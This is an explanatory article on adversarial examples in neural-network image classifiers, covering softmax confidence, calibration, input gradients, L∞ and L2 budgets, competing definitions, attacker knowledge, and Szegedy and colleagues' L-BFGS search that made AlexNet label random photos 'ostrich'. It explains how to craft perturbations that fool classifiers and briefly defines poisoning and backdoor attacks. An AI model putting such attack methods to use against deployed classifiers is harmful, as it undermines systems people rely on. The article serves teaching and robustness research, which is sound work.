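# Adversarial examples in neural-network classifiers: what they are, how they work, and the panda classified as a gibbon

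## What does an image classifier compute, and what is its confidence?

An image classifier is a program that picks one label for a picture from a fixed list. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled correctly and changed its pixels by amounts too small to see. The classifier then labelled the photograph "gibbon" with high confidence.

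Stating that result exactly requires some arithmetic, because "too small to see" refers to a change in the numbers that make up a picture, and "high confidence" refers to a number that the classifier computes from them.

### A picture as a list of numbers

A colour picture on a computer is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, the neural network used as the classifier in the panda experiment. Its only input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Arranged in one long row, these numbers form a vector, usually written x.

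Image files commonly store each of these numbers in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. Programs then rescale the levels to suit the network, commonly to one of three scales.

| Scale | How to get it from the stored value | Size of one 8-bit step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | leave it alone | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | divide by 255 | 1/255, about 0.0039 |
| −1 to 1 | divide by 127.5 and subtract 1 | 2/255, about 0.0078 |

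One step is a natural unit for measuring small changes, because an 8-bit file discards anything finer. How many steps a change of 0.01 represents depends on the scale. It is about two and a half steps on the scale from 0 to 1, and about one and a quarter on the scale from −1 to 1. TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM*, a tutorial on the FGSM attack, uses both scales. It feeds its network a photograph on the −1 to 1 scale and converts it to the 0 to 1 scale for display. GoogLeNet's own preparation also subtracts a mean from the values, which doesn't change the difference between two pictures.

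Many experiments in this field use pictures from three labelled collections. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges took from a larger American government set (*The MNIST Database*). The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the pictures as 28-by-28 grey-scale grids, so each is 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Krizhevsky, one of its makers, stores each picture as 3,072 bytes, one for each colour value. The version of ImageNet used in its yearly competition has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, some as similar as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog".

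AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two networks that competed on ImageNet, come up often. Both are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. AlexNet was the first convolutional network to win the competition, as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and GoogLeNet won it in 2014. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey, reports that GoogLeNet has 7 million adjustable numbers and AlexNet has 60 million.

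### From pixels to probabilities

Those adjustable numbers are the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products; most layers then replace any negative sum with zero and pass the results on. GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights. The last one takes 1,024 numbers and computes 1,000 raw scores, one for each ImageNet class. These scores, called logits, can be any number, positive or negative. The network returns the class with the largest logit as its label.

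Logits are awkward to read, so a final step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities. For K classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The network returns the label with the largest of these probabilities, and that probability is its confidence.

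Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 4.48, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 8.85. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives about 51%, 31% and 19%, which add up to 101% because of rounding. The classifier therefore returns the first class with a confidence of 51%.

The gap between two logits fixes the ratio of their probabilities, whatever the other classes do. The sum under the line is the same for every class and cancels:

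$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \exp(z_a - z_b)$$

In the example, each class's logit is 0.5 higher than the next, and exp(0.5) is 1.65, which is the ratio of 51 to 31 and, within rounding, of 31 to 19. Adding 100 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps between logits. The ratio grows exponentially with the gap, so a lead of 5 gives odds of 148 to 1. If a change to the picture moves a rival class from 5 behind to 5 ahead, the odds go from 148 to 1 against it to 148 to 1 in its favour, and the new label has as much confidence as the old one had.

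Real leads are often wider than that. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on making classifiers harder to copy from their outputs, measures the gap between the top two logits. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the median gap was 14.4, or odds of about 1.8 million to 1, and the median confidence was above 0.99999. But on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of picture in 100 classes, a tenth of the pictures had a gap of 0.7 or less, so the leading class was at most about twice as probable as the runner-up.

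### Why a high confidence is no guarantee

Multiplying the three logits in the example by ten gives 15, 10 and 5. Their order is the same, so the label is the same, but the classifier's confidence rises from 51% to 99.3%. If the classifier did this with every picture, it would make exactly the same mistakes as before. Its confidence can change while its accuracy stays the same because the softmax formula contains no term for how often the network is right.

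We therefore have to measure whether a network's confidence matches its rate of correct answers, a match called calibration. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. To test a network, they sorted its predictions into groups by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct labels, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the average gap was 16.5 percentage points, and confidence was well above accuracy. Dividing all the logits by one well-chosen constant, the reverse of the multiplication above, reduced the gap to 1.3 points without changing any labels.

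Neural networks are not always overconfident. Minderer and colleagues found several newer families of ImageNet classifiers to be both accurate and well calibrated, and Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found underconfidence in still newer ones. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet pictures but had an average gap of 9.4 points between confidence and accuracy, mostly because its confidence was too low. An older network with 81.8% accuracy had a gap of 3.8 points. *ADS-C* still describes modern networks as systematically overconfident, but its supporting figures show only how high their confidence is. A median confidence close to 1 may be justified for a network that is right on nearly every test picture. Whether confidence is too high or too low seems to depend on the network, its training and the pictures.

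Even perfect calibration would not make a network's confidence reliable for every picture, because calibration is a property of averages. A network that is right on 99% of the test pictures to which it gives a confidence of 0.99 can still be wrong about a picture that someone has chosen because it falls in the other 1%, or about a picture unlike any in the test set. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the second case by giving 10,000 pictures of random noise to a network trained on MNIST digits. For 98.35% of them, the network put more than half of its probability on one digit, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%. Softmax accounts for part of this, since its outputs must add up to 1 over the ten digits and leave no room for "none of these". When the researchers replaced it with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, the network still mistook 68% of the noise pictures for digits.

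### The loss and its two gradients

Training needs a single number that measures how badly the network did on a picture. This is the loss, J. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y:

$$J(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

Here θ stands for all the weights. In the three-class example, the loss is −log 0.51, or about 0.68, if the first class is correct, and 1.68 if the third is correct. The loss falls towards zero as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

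Guo and colleagues trace some of the overconfidence they measured to this formula. Once a network labels almost every training picture correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence in the correct labels. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss on a picture from about 0.010 to 0.001 without changing the label.

To lower the loss, a training program computes a gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight rises while everything else stays fixed. For GoogLeNet, this list has about 7 million entries, one for each weight. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many pictures.

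The same kind of calculation can treat the weights as fixed and the pixel values as variable. The result is the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry for each input value, or 150,528 entries for GoogLeNet. If the entry for the red value of some pixel is 0.2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.002, and reducing it by 0.01 lowers the loss by about as much. These estimates hold only for small changes, because the gradient changes as the picture does. The calculation takes little computation because the chain rule of calculus, applied backwards from the loss through the layers, gives all the entries together.

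Training has no use for changes to the picture, but attacks do. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, write the two activities as a matched pair of problems:

$$\text{training:}\ \min_{\theta}\, J(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \text{attack:}\ \max_{\delta}\, J(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small on a given set of pictures, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes a picture to make the loss large. The change is called a perturbation, δ, and is a list of numbers to add to the picture. A large loss means that the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, so some other label usually has a higher one. The attacker has to keep δ small, since otherwise they could just replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. This requires a way to measure the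 size of δ.

### Two ways to measure a change

A norm is a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single size. Two norms matter most here. The L∞ norm (pronounced "L-infinity") is the largest change to any one value, ignoring signs. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

For a picture of only four values, suppose δ is (0.01, −0.02, 0, 0.02). The largest change is 0.02, so the L∞ norm is 0.02. The squares are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.0009, so the L2 norm is 0.03. A perturbation that changes all four values by 0.02 has the same L∞ norm but a larger L2 norm, 0.04. A perturbation of (0.03, 0, 0, 0) has the same L2 norm as δ but a larger L∞ norm, 0.03.

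A limit on the L∞ norm caps the change to each value, so an attacker can change every value by the full amount. A limit on the L2 norm caps the total change, which the attacker can spread over many values or concentrate in a few. On full-sized pictures, the two norms can differ greatly. Changing all 150,528 values of a GoogLeNet input by 0.01 gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 3.9. The same change to all 784 values of an MNIST digit gives an L2 norm of 0.28. An L2 limit therefore means little without the size of the picture, and an L∞ limit means little without the pixel scale.

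Neither norm measures how different two images look to a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many of its pixel values a great deal, because edges move from one pixel to the next, but people would still recognise the subject. Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and shifts among the natural changes that limits on such norms don't capture.

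## What is an adversarial example?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for images altered so slightly that people saw no difference, but a neural network labelled them differently. Researchers have since used the term more widely. They still disagree about whether the change has to be small and who decides that a label is wrong, but most experiments use one formal definition, which the altered panda image meets.

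### The formal definition

Let f be a classifier that turns n pixel values, on the scale from 0 to 1, into a label. Start from a clean image x that f labels correctly, so that f(x) = y, and add a perturbation δ. The sum x + δ is an adversarial example if

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n, \qquad f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

The number ε is the budget, the largest perturbation that the rules allow in a stated norm and on a stated pixel scale.

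The condition x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ keeps the result a valid image. A pixel value of 0.995 can rise by only 0.005 before reaching full brightness, even if the budget is 0.01. In an 8-bit file, every value must also be a multiple of 1/255. The requirement that f(x) = y excludes images that the classifier got wrong before the perturbation.

The definition above allows any wrong label, so it describes an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and must make f(x + δ) = t. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), the write-up of a keynote lecture, gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition. The door stays shut if the system mistakes the intruder for another stranger, so the intruder has to pass for a particular person who has access. Someone on a list of banned visitors has an easier task, because any wrong name gets them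 in.

A successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, since t is not y. A classifier therefore can't be more resistant to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones under the same budget, though some papers have reported that result. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call it a hardness inversion and take it as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete, for instance because the attack got stuck partway through its search.

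### The smallest change, or the most damage

Attackers can turn this definition into a calculation in two ways. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) = t \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The solution is the closest image to x that the classifier labels t. Finding this image exactly is hard when the classifier is a neural network, so it was approximated with a search method called L-BFGS.

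The alternative is to fix the budget and do as much damage as possible within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues posed the problem this way, using the L∞ norm. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a label t and minimizes its loss, J(θ, x + δ, t), within the budget. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used the targeted version to make images, which they then tested on people.

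A large loss doesn't always mean a wrong label. With 1,000 classes, a loss above log 1000, or about 6.9, means that the correct label has a probability below 1 in 1,000, so some other label must have a higher one. A loss below log 2, or about 0.69, means that the correct label has a probability above one half, so the classifier chooses it. Between those values, the predicted label could be right or wrong, and the experimenter has to check it.

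Suppose that for one photograph of a panda, the smallest L∞ change that yields "gibbon" is 0.004, the smallest that yields "school bus" is 0.02, and no change smaller than 0.004 yields any wrong label. With a budget of 0.01, an untargeted attack can succeed, and so can one targeting "gibbon", but one targeting "school bus" cannot. If d(x) is the smallest change to an image x that yields any wrong label (0.004 here), then the classifier's robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which d(x) is greater than ε.

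Knowing d(x) for every test image would therefore give the robust accuracy at every budget. A fixed-budget test gives it at only one budget but can take far less computation. The method that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda needs a single gradient per image, whereas the L-BFGS search solves an optimisation problem for each one.

Errors in both calculations make the classifier look more robust than it is. A search for the smallest change may find one that works but isn't the smallest, and a fixed-budget attack may fail where a better one would succeed. Gilmer and colleagues point out that measuring robustness exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They count 18 proposed defences that proved weaker than first reported when other researchers attacked them harder.

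### What the attacker knows

The formal definition does not restrict how the attacker finds δ. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the input gradient directly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use the term for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data. They acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption. It is used to test a system against the worst case.

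A black-box attacker has no access to the classifier's weights but may be able to send it images and see its output, which can be a list of probabilities or only the winning label. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. An attacker who can't send any queries can make the adversarial example on their own network and hope that it also fools the target classifier.

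Many real situations lie in between. For example, an attacker might know the network's design but not its weights, which NIST's taxonomy calls gray-box. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for quite different amounts of access and asks researchers to state what their attacker can see.

He also asks them to state who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender trains a classifier, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the finished classifier and adapt to it. The white-box setting assumes that the defender commits first, and Goodfellow gives this order as the main reason the problem was still unsolved in 2018.

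### How the wording has changed

Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to find an "imperceptible non-random perturbation" of a test image that changed the network's prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced "imperceptible" with "small but intentionally worst-case" and added that the model gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" allowed changes of up to 0.25 to the pixels of MNIST digits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size are easy to see, although people can still read the digits. Because its definition of an adversarial example included confidence, the paper could describe one kind of classifier, the RBF network, as naturally immune. The units of an RBF network respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. Under attack, the network got 55.4% of the digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes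 was 1.2%. Under a definition that ignores confidence, that error rate means the network isn't immune.

Two definitions from 2017 emphasize intent. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2017) describes an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has modified "very slightly" with the intention of making a classifier mislabel it. The paper adds that people often don't notice the change, but it doesn't make this a condition. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI blog post by Goodfellow and five others, defines adversarial examples as inputs that attackers deliberately design so that a model will get them wrong. This definition leaves out the clean image, the limit on the size of the change and the high confidence, although the post's first illustration is the panda.

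Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, prefers the blog post's definition, though he concedes the field has no standard one. To show how broad his preferred definition is, he offers a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model could describe only as "material". He altered no pixels, but he deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse the model.

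On his reading, an input can be an adversarial example even if it fails to fool the classifier. If only successes counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare two classifiers. Papers often switch between the two senses. Goodfellow and colleagues' summary describes inputs that produce an incorrect answer, yet their results include a network that misclassified 89.4% of "our adversarial examples", so the term also covered the 10.6% that the network classified correctly.

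NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example by its success, as a modified testing sample that induces "misclassification or misbehavior" in a model at deployment time. "Misbehavior" extends the term to models that do something other than classify. The entry sets no limit on the size of the modification and doesn't require an attacker, so a badly compressed photograph would qualify if the compression caused a classifier to get it wrong. Elsewhere in the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues add that the sample resembles the original and that the attacker chooses the result.

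### Who decides that the answer is wrong?

Elsayed and colleagues' experiment on people is hard to reconcile with two common beliefs about adversarial examples, that the change must be imperceptible and that a "mistake" means disagreement with human judgement. If the change had to be imperceptible, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because a person who gives a different answer has perceived something different. This requirement is also hard to apply to text, where changing even one character is visible. If a mistake meant disagreement with human judgement, people could not make mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where the right answer doesn't depend on what people say and people in a hurry are probably not very good at finding it.

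Pictures have no such independent test. A photograph of a panda has a correct label because a panda stood in front of the camera, but an altered photograph doesn't record a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues call the question of its true class philosophically difficult. They adopt the convention that a small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged, so they count x + δ as misclassified if the classifier's label for it differs from the label people gave x.

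Hardly anyone would dispute that an image keeps its correct label when its pixels change by one or two 8-bit steps. This assumption must fail for larger changes, and on MNIST it fails by an L∞ budget of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same plain grey square, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, and one square cannot have the correct label of every original digit.

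Smaller budgets than that can also produce contradictory labels. Goodfellow compared MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s, and found that the closest pair was 0.76 apart in the L∞ norm. An image halfway between them is 0.38 from each, so it would get both labels under any budget of 0.38 or more.

The L2 norm is worse at separating noise from a change of digit. The closest pair by that measure, a 4 and a 9, was 2.83 apart, but a 4 with random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel was 4.8 from the original. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noisy 4 would also let an attacker redraw a 4 as a 9. An L∞ limit prevents this because it caps the change to each pixel, so the attacker can't make large changes to the few pixels that distinguish the two digits.

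Besides keeping the change hidden, the budget ε lets experimenters label an altered image by copying the label of a nearby clean one. Asking people to label every altered image would be slow and expensive. Goodfellow therefore wants ε to be as large as possible without changing the image's true class, so that a test covers as many inputs as possible.

Even a well-chosen budget leaves out many images whose class is obvious, such as a photograph shifted by one pixel. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest MNIST defence of the time, a network trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They repainted the background of each digit freely but left the strokes and a two-pixel margin around them unchanged. A person could still read the digits, but the network classified none of them correctly.

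### Do real attackers need a small budget?

Gilmer and colleagues use such cases to argue that most research on defences has studied a setting with little connection to security. They found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random clean image and may only make changes with a small norm. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, but found no convincing example.

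The attackers in their own examples have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers don't mind a cropped picture or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer can draw an advertisement from scratch and has no clean image to stay close to. Researchers often justify studying small perturbations with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car, but an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning.

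Later evidence about real attacks is consistent with this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples about which the detector was uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without computing any gradients.

In the paper itself, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on some points. They argue that a defence that increases ordinary errors should make a system less secure, since a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space ought to be easier to attack. Goodfellow answers that the volume these errors occupy usually doesn't matter. An attacker cares whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and whether other models share them. The attack on the panda reaches a set of points with zero volume, but for most undefended models that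 set very probably contains an error.

He also defends the study of small perturbations as basic research. In his lecture he calls the norm-limited game "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is convenient, and says it is not a current security problem. He therefore agrees with his co-authors' main criticism. It is still unclear whether progress in the game carries over to anything else. Researchers had hoped it would, but the joint paper reports that the best defences amounted to training directly for the chosen norm and did not seem to help against other kinds of attack.

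### What falls outside the definition

Random noise is usually a poor attack. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% right. The adversarial perturbations were much smaller, typically about 0.06 per pixel, yet the networks they were made for got every digit wrong. Random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out in their effect on the loss, whereas an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up.

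But an attacker can use randomness to find mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues drew lines at random angles across MNIST digits until the classifier made a mistake, which took a median of six queries. Such a picture counts as an adversarial example under the 2017 wording, because someone searched for a mistake and kept the picture that caused it.

Ordinary errors, which a classifier makes on clean images, do not meet the condition that f(x) = y. Published error rates under attack, which usually count every test image for which f(x + δ) is wrong, still include them. If a classifier mislabels 5% of clean images and 40% of attacked ones, the attack accounts for 35 percentage points. An attacker can also exploit ordinary errors by submitting unaltered images until one is misclassified, then reusing that image.

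In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training pictures so that the network learns the wrong weights, whereas an adversarial example leaves the weights alone and changes only the input to the trained classifier. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first poisons the training data so that the network reacts to some pattern, such as a small white square, and later adds that pattern to a test image. Vassilev and colleagues class backdoor attacks as poisoning.

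Goodfellow and colleagues use a separate name, rubbish-class examples, for inputs that a person would put in none of the available categories. Others call them fooling images. Examples include the noise images that their MNIST network classified as digits. Noise has no correct label y, so the researchers counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above 50%.

The 98.35% error rate on noise came from a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. By the same rule, a simple classifier with one layer of weights erred on 59.8% of such pictures and the RBF network on none. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network erred on 93.4% of 1,000 noise pictures. Almost half of its errors were "frog", and none were "airplane". To produce a missing class, the researchers moved the noise one step in the direction that raised that class's probability.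 This worked 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes, and 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the hardest. They also trained a maxout network to make no errors on plain noise, but it still erred on noise moved in this way.

The formal definition and the 2017 wording give different answers in half of these six cases:

| Case | Formal definition | 2017 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A panda photograph, altered within the budget, that the classifier labels "gibbon" | Yes | Yes |
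| The same attack on another photograph, which the classifier still labels correctly | No: the label is right | Yes: the attacker designed it to cause a mistake |
| An apple that someone photographs in a mesh bag to confuse a model | No: there is no clean image and no δ | Yes |
| An unaltered holiday photograph that the classifier gets wrong | No: f(x) was never y | No: nobody designed it |
| Mislabelled pictures that an attacker slips into the training data | No: the attack changes the weights | No: they are not inputs to the finished model |
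| Random noise that someone has moved towards "airplane" | No: noise has no correct label | Yes, if "airplane" counts as a mistake |

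## How were adversarial examples found in neural networks?

In Scale AI's interview *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy, a researcher at Google, says he found adversarial examples in 2011 and then set the work aside for almost two years, which he attributes to laziness. He and his manager had planned a paper called "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he never got round to writing it. Then Wojciech Zaremba, of New York University, suggested a joint paper on several odd properties of neural networks. Some of the people involved decided their own material wasn't interesting enough, so the paper that went online in December 2013 was mostly about Szegedy's discovery.

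Researchers had been treating single units in a network's upper layers as detectors of particular things, such as white flowers. But Szegedy and colleagues also found that the images that most strongly activated a random combination of units had as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single unit.

### What they expected to find

Deep networks can correctly label an object seen from a viewpoint missing from the training pictures, even though the new picture is far from all of them in pixel values. Researchers credited this ability to the networks' many layers. They took for granted that a network that had learned to label a picture correctly would also give the same label to every picture within some small radius of it, since a tiny change to the pixels doesn't turn one object into another. Many older machine-learning methods build in this smoothness assumption by giving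 similar labels to nearby inputs.

Szegedy and colleagues tested the assumption by searching for exceptions. They compared their search to hard-negative mining, in which programmers train a model more heavily on the training pictures it gets wrong. Mining can only find mistakes already in the collection, but an optimisation method can create new ones by slightly changing any picture.

### The search for the smallest change

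Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label t. A computer can't follow a gradient towards the condition f(x + δ) = t, because the label stays the same until the moment it flips. The loss for t has no such problem, since it falls steadily as t becomes more probable. So they replaced the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,|\delta| + J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

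The first term penalizes the size of the perturbation, and the second penalizes failing to reach t. The constant c sets their relative weight.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that there are only two classes and that the attacker can change the picture in only one direction, by an amount s. Let the correct label's logit lead over t be 4 − 100s, so that the label flips at s = 0.04. The loss for t is then log(1 + exp(4 − 100s)), and each value of c has its own best s:

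| c | Best s | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | correct |
| 60 | 0.036 | correct |
| 40 | 0.044 | t |
| 10 | 0.062 | t |
| 1 | 0.086 | t |

When c is large, the best solution is to leave the picture unchanged or change it too little to produce t. When c is small, the search goes well past the point where the label changes, to make t more probable. The smallest perturbation that works therefore comes from the largest c that still produces t, which is just under 50 here. Szegedy and colleagues write that they searched for the minimum c, but this must be a slip, because in their formula any c close enough to zero works, and lowering it only makes the perturbation larger. Searching for the minimum would be right if c multiplied the loss instead of the size.

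They minimised the sum for each c with a standard method, box-constrained L-BFGS. Plain gradient descent moves a short way downhill, computes the gradient again and repeats. L-BFGS also compares the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, which allows longer and better-aimed steps. The L stands for "limited-memory", because the method stores only those few steps. A full record of how the slope changes would need an entry for every pair of pixel values, or about 23 billion entries for a picture of 150,528 values. "Box-constrained" means that the method keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

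This procedure finds the exact minimum if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips where the search could get stuck. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the search finds only an approximation.

The paper's abstract describes the method as "maximizing the network's prediction error", which would be an untargeted attack, but the search in the body of the paper is targeted. The two would be equivalent if there were only two classes, but AlexNet has 1,000.

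### Ostriches and digits

The paper's figure for AlexNet shows photographs next to their altered versions, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich, Struthio camelus", the label the researchers had chosen. The originals and altered versions are hard to tell apart, so a column between them shows the differences magnified ten times. Szegedy and colleagues say they chose the photographs strictly at random and dropped none afterwards, which makes the figure much stronger evidence than a few striking cases would be.

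They measured each perturbation by its distortion, the square root of the average squared change per pixel value:

$$\text{distortion} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The average distortion over 64 examples for AlexNet was 0.006508. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the condition on x + δ implies, this is about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file. Distortion is a kind of average, so some values may have changed by more. For a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture, this distortion corresponds to an L2 norm of about 2.5.

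Szegedy and colleagues got the same result with a second large network, which had about a billion weights and had been trained without labels on about 10 million images from YouTube. They added a simple classifier on top to detect cars, then altered pictures of cars until the classifier no longer recognised them.

On MNIST, they were able to compare several classifiers. For each one, they altered the training digits until it misclassified all of them, and recorded the average distortion required. The last column below is the distortion multiplied by 28, the square root of the 784 pixels.

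| Classifier | Error on clean test digits | Average distortion | As an L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder of 400 units with softmax on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

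The linear classifiers have a single layer of weights. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss to keep a model simple. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here, the outputs of its 400 units are the input to the softmax classifier.

Before the attack, the two networks with hidden layers labelled all of these training digits correctly. A distortion of about 0.06 reduced their accuracy to 0%, so they failed on images very similar to ones they had learned from. Random noise about sixteen times as large left about half of the digits correctly labelled.

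Szegedy and colleagues discuss adversarial examples as a puzzle about deep networks, whose output is a highly nonlinear function of the input. Yet a linear classifier with weak weight decay was about as easy to fool, so depth can't be the whole cause. Goodfellow and colleagues later built their own explanation on this point. Extreme weight decay more than doubled the distortion the attack needed, but the classifier then got a fifth of ordinary test digits wrong. The average perturbation used against it also had a length of 3.9, more than the distance of 2.83 between the closest 4 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison, so the change was no longer subtle.

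Many of the altered digits also fooled classifiers they were not made to fool, including some trained on different images of digits. Szegedy and colleagues had expected the exact perturbation to depend on chance details of one training run. They took this result as evidence that adversarial examples were not caused by overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data.

They also mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, continually replacing some of the examples with new ones. The network's error on unaltered test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain appeared only when they also made adversarial versions of the hidden layers' outputs and trained the layers above on those. Because these error rates are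 for unaltered digits, they don't show whether the network became harder to fool.

### How much can a network magnify a change?

To account for the effect, Szegedy and colleagues asked how much each layer could magnify a small change on its way through the network. Write $\phi_k$ for the function that layer k computes. Its Lipschitz constant $L_k$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|\phi_k(u+\delta) - \phi_k(u)\|_2 \le L_k\,\|\delta\|_2$$

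holds for every input u and every change δ. For a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, this is the greatest factor by which the table can lengthen any vector. Replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two vectors further apart, so that step adds nothing. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most six. The product of all the layers' constants is therefore an upper limit for the network.

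AlexNet has eight layers with weights. The bounds for its five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for its last three layers were 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of all eight bounds is about 790,000.

A limit that high allows for adversarial examples but doesn't prove that any exist. The product is reached only if every layer applies its greatest stretch to the same change, which need not happen. Suppose the first layer turns (a, b) into (2a, b) and the second turns (a, b) into (a, 3b). Their constants are 2 and 3, which multiply to 6. But each layer stretches a direction that the other leaves alone, so together they turn (a, b) into (2a, 3b), and no change grows by more than a factor of 3. Over eight layers, the overestimate can be very large.

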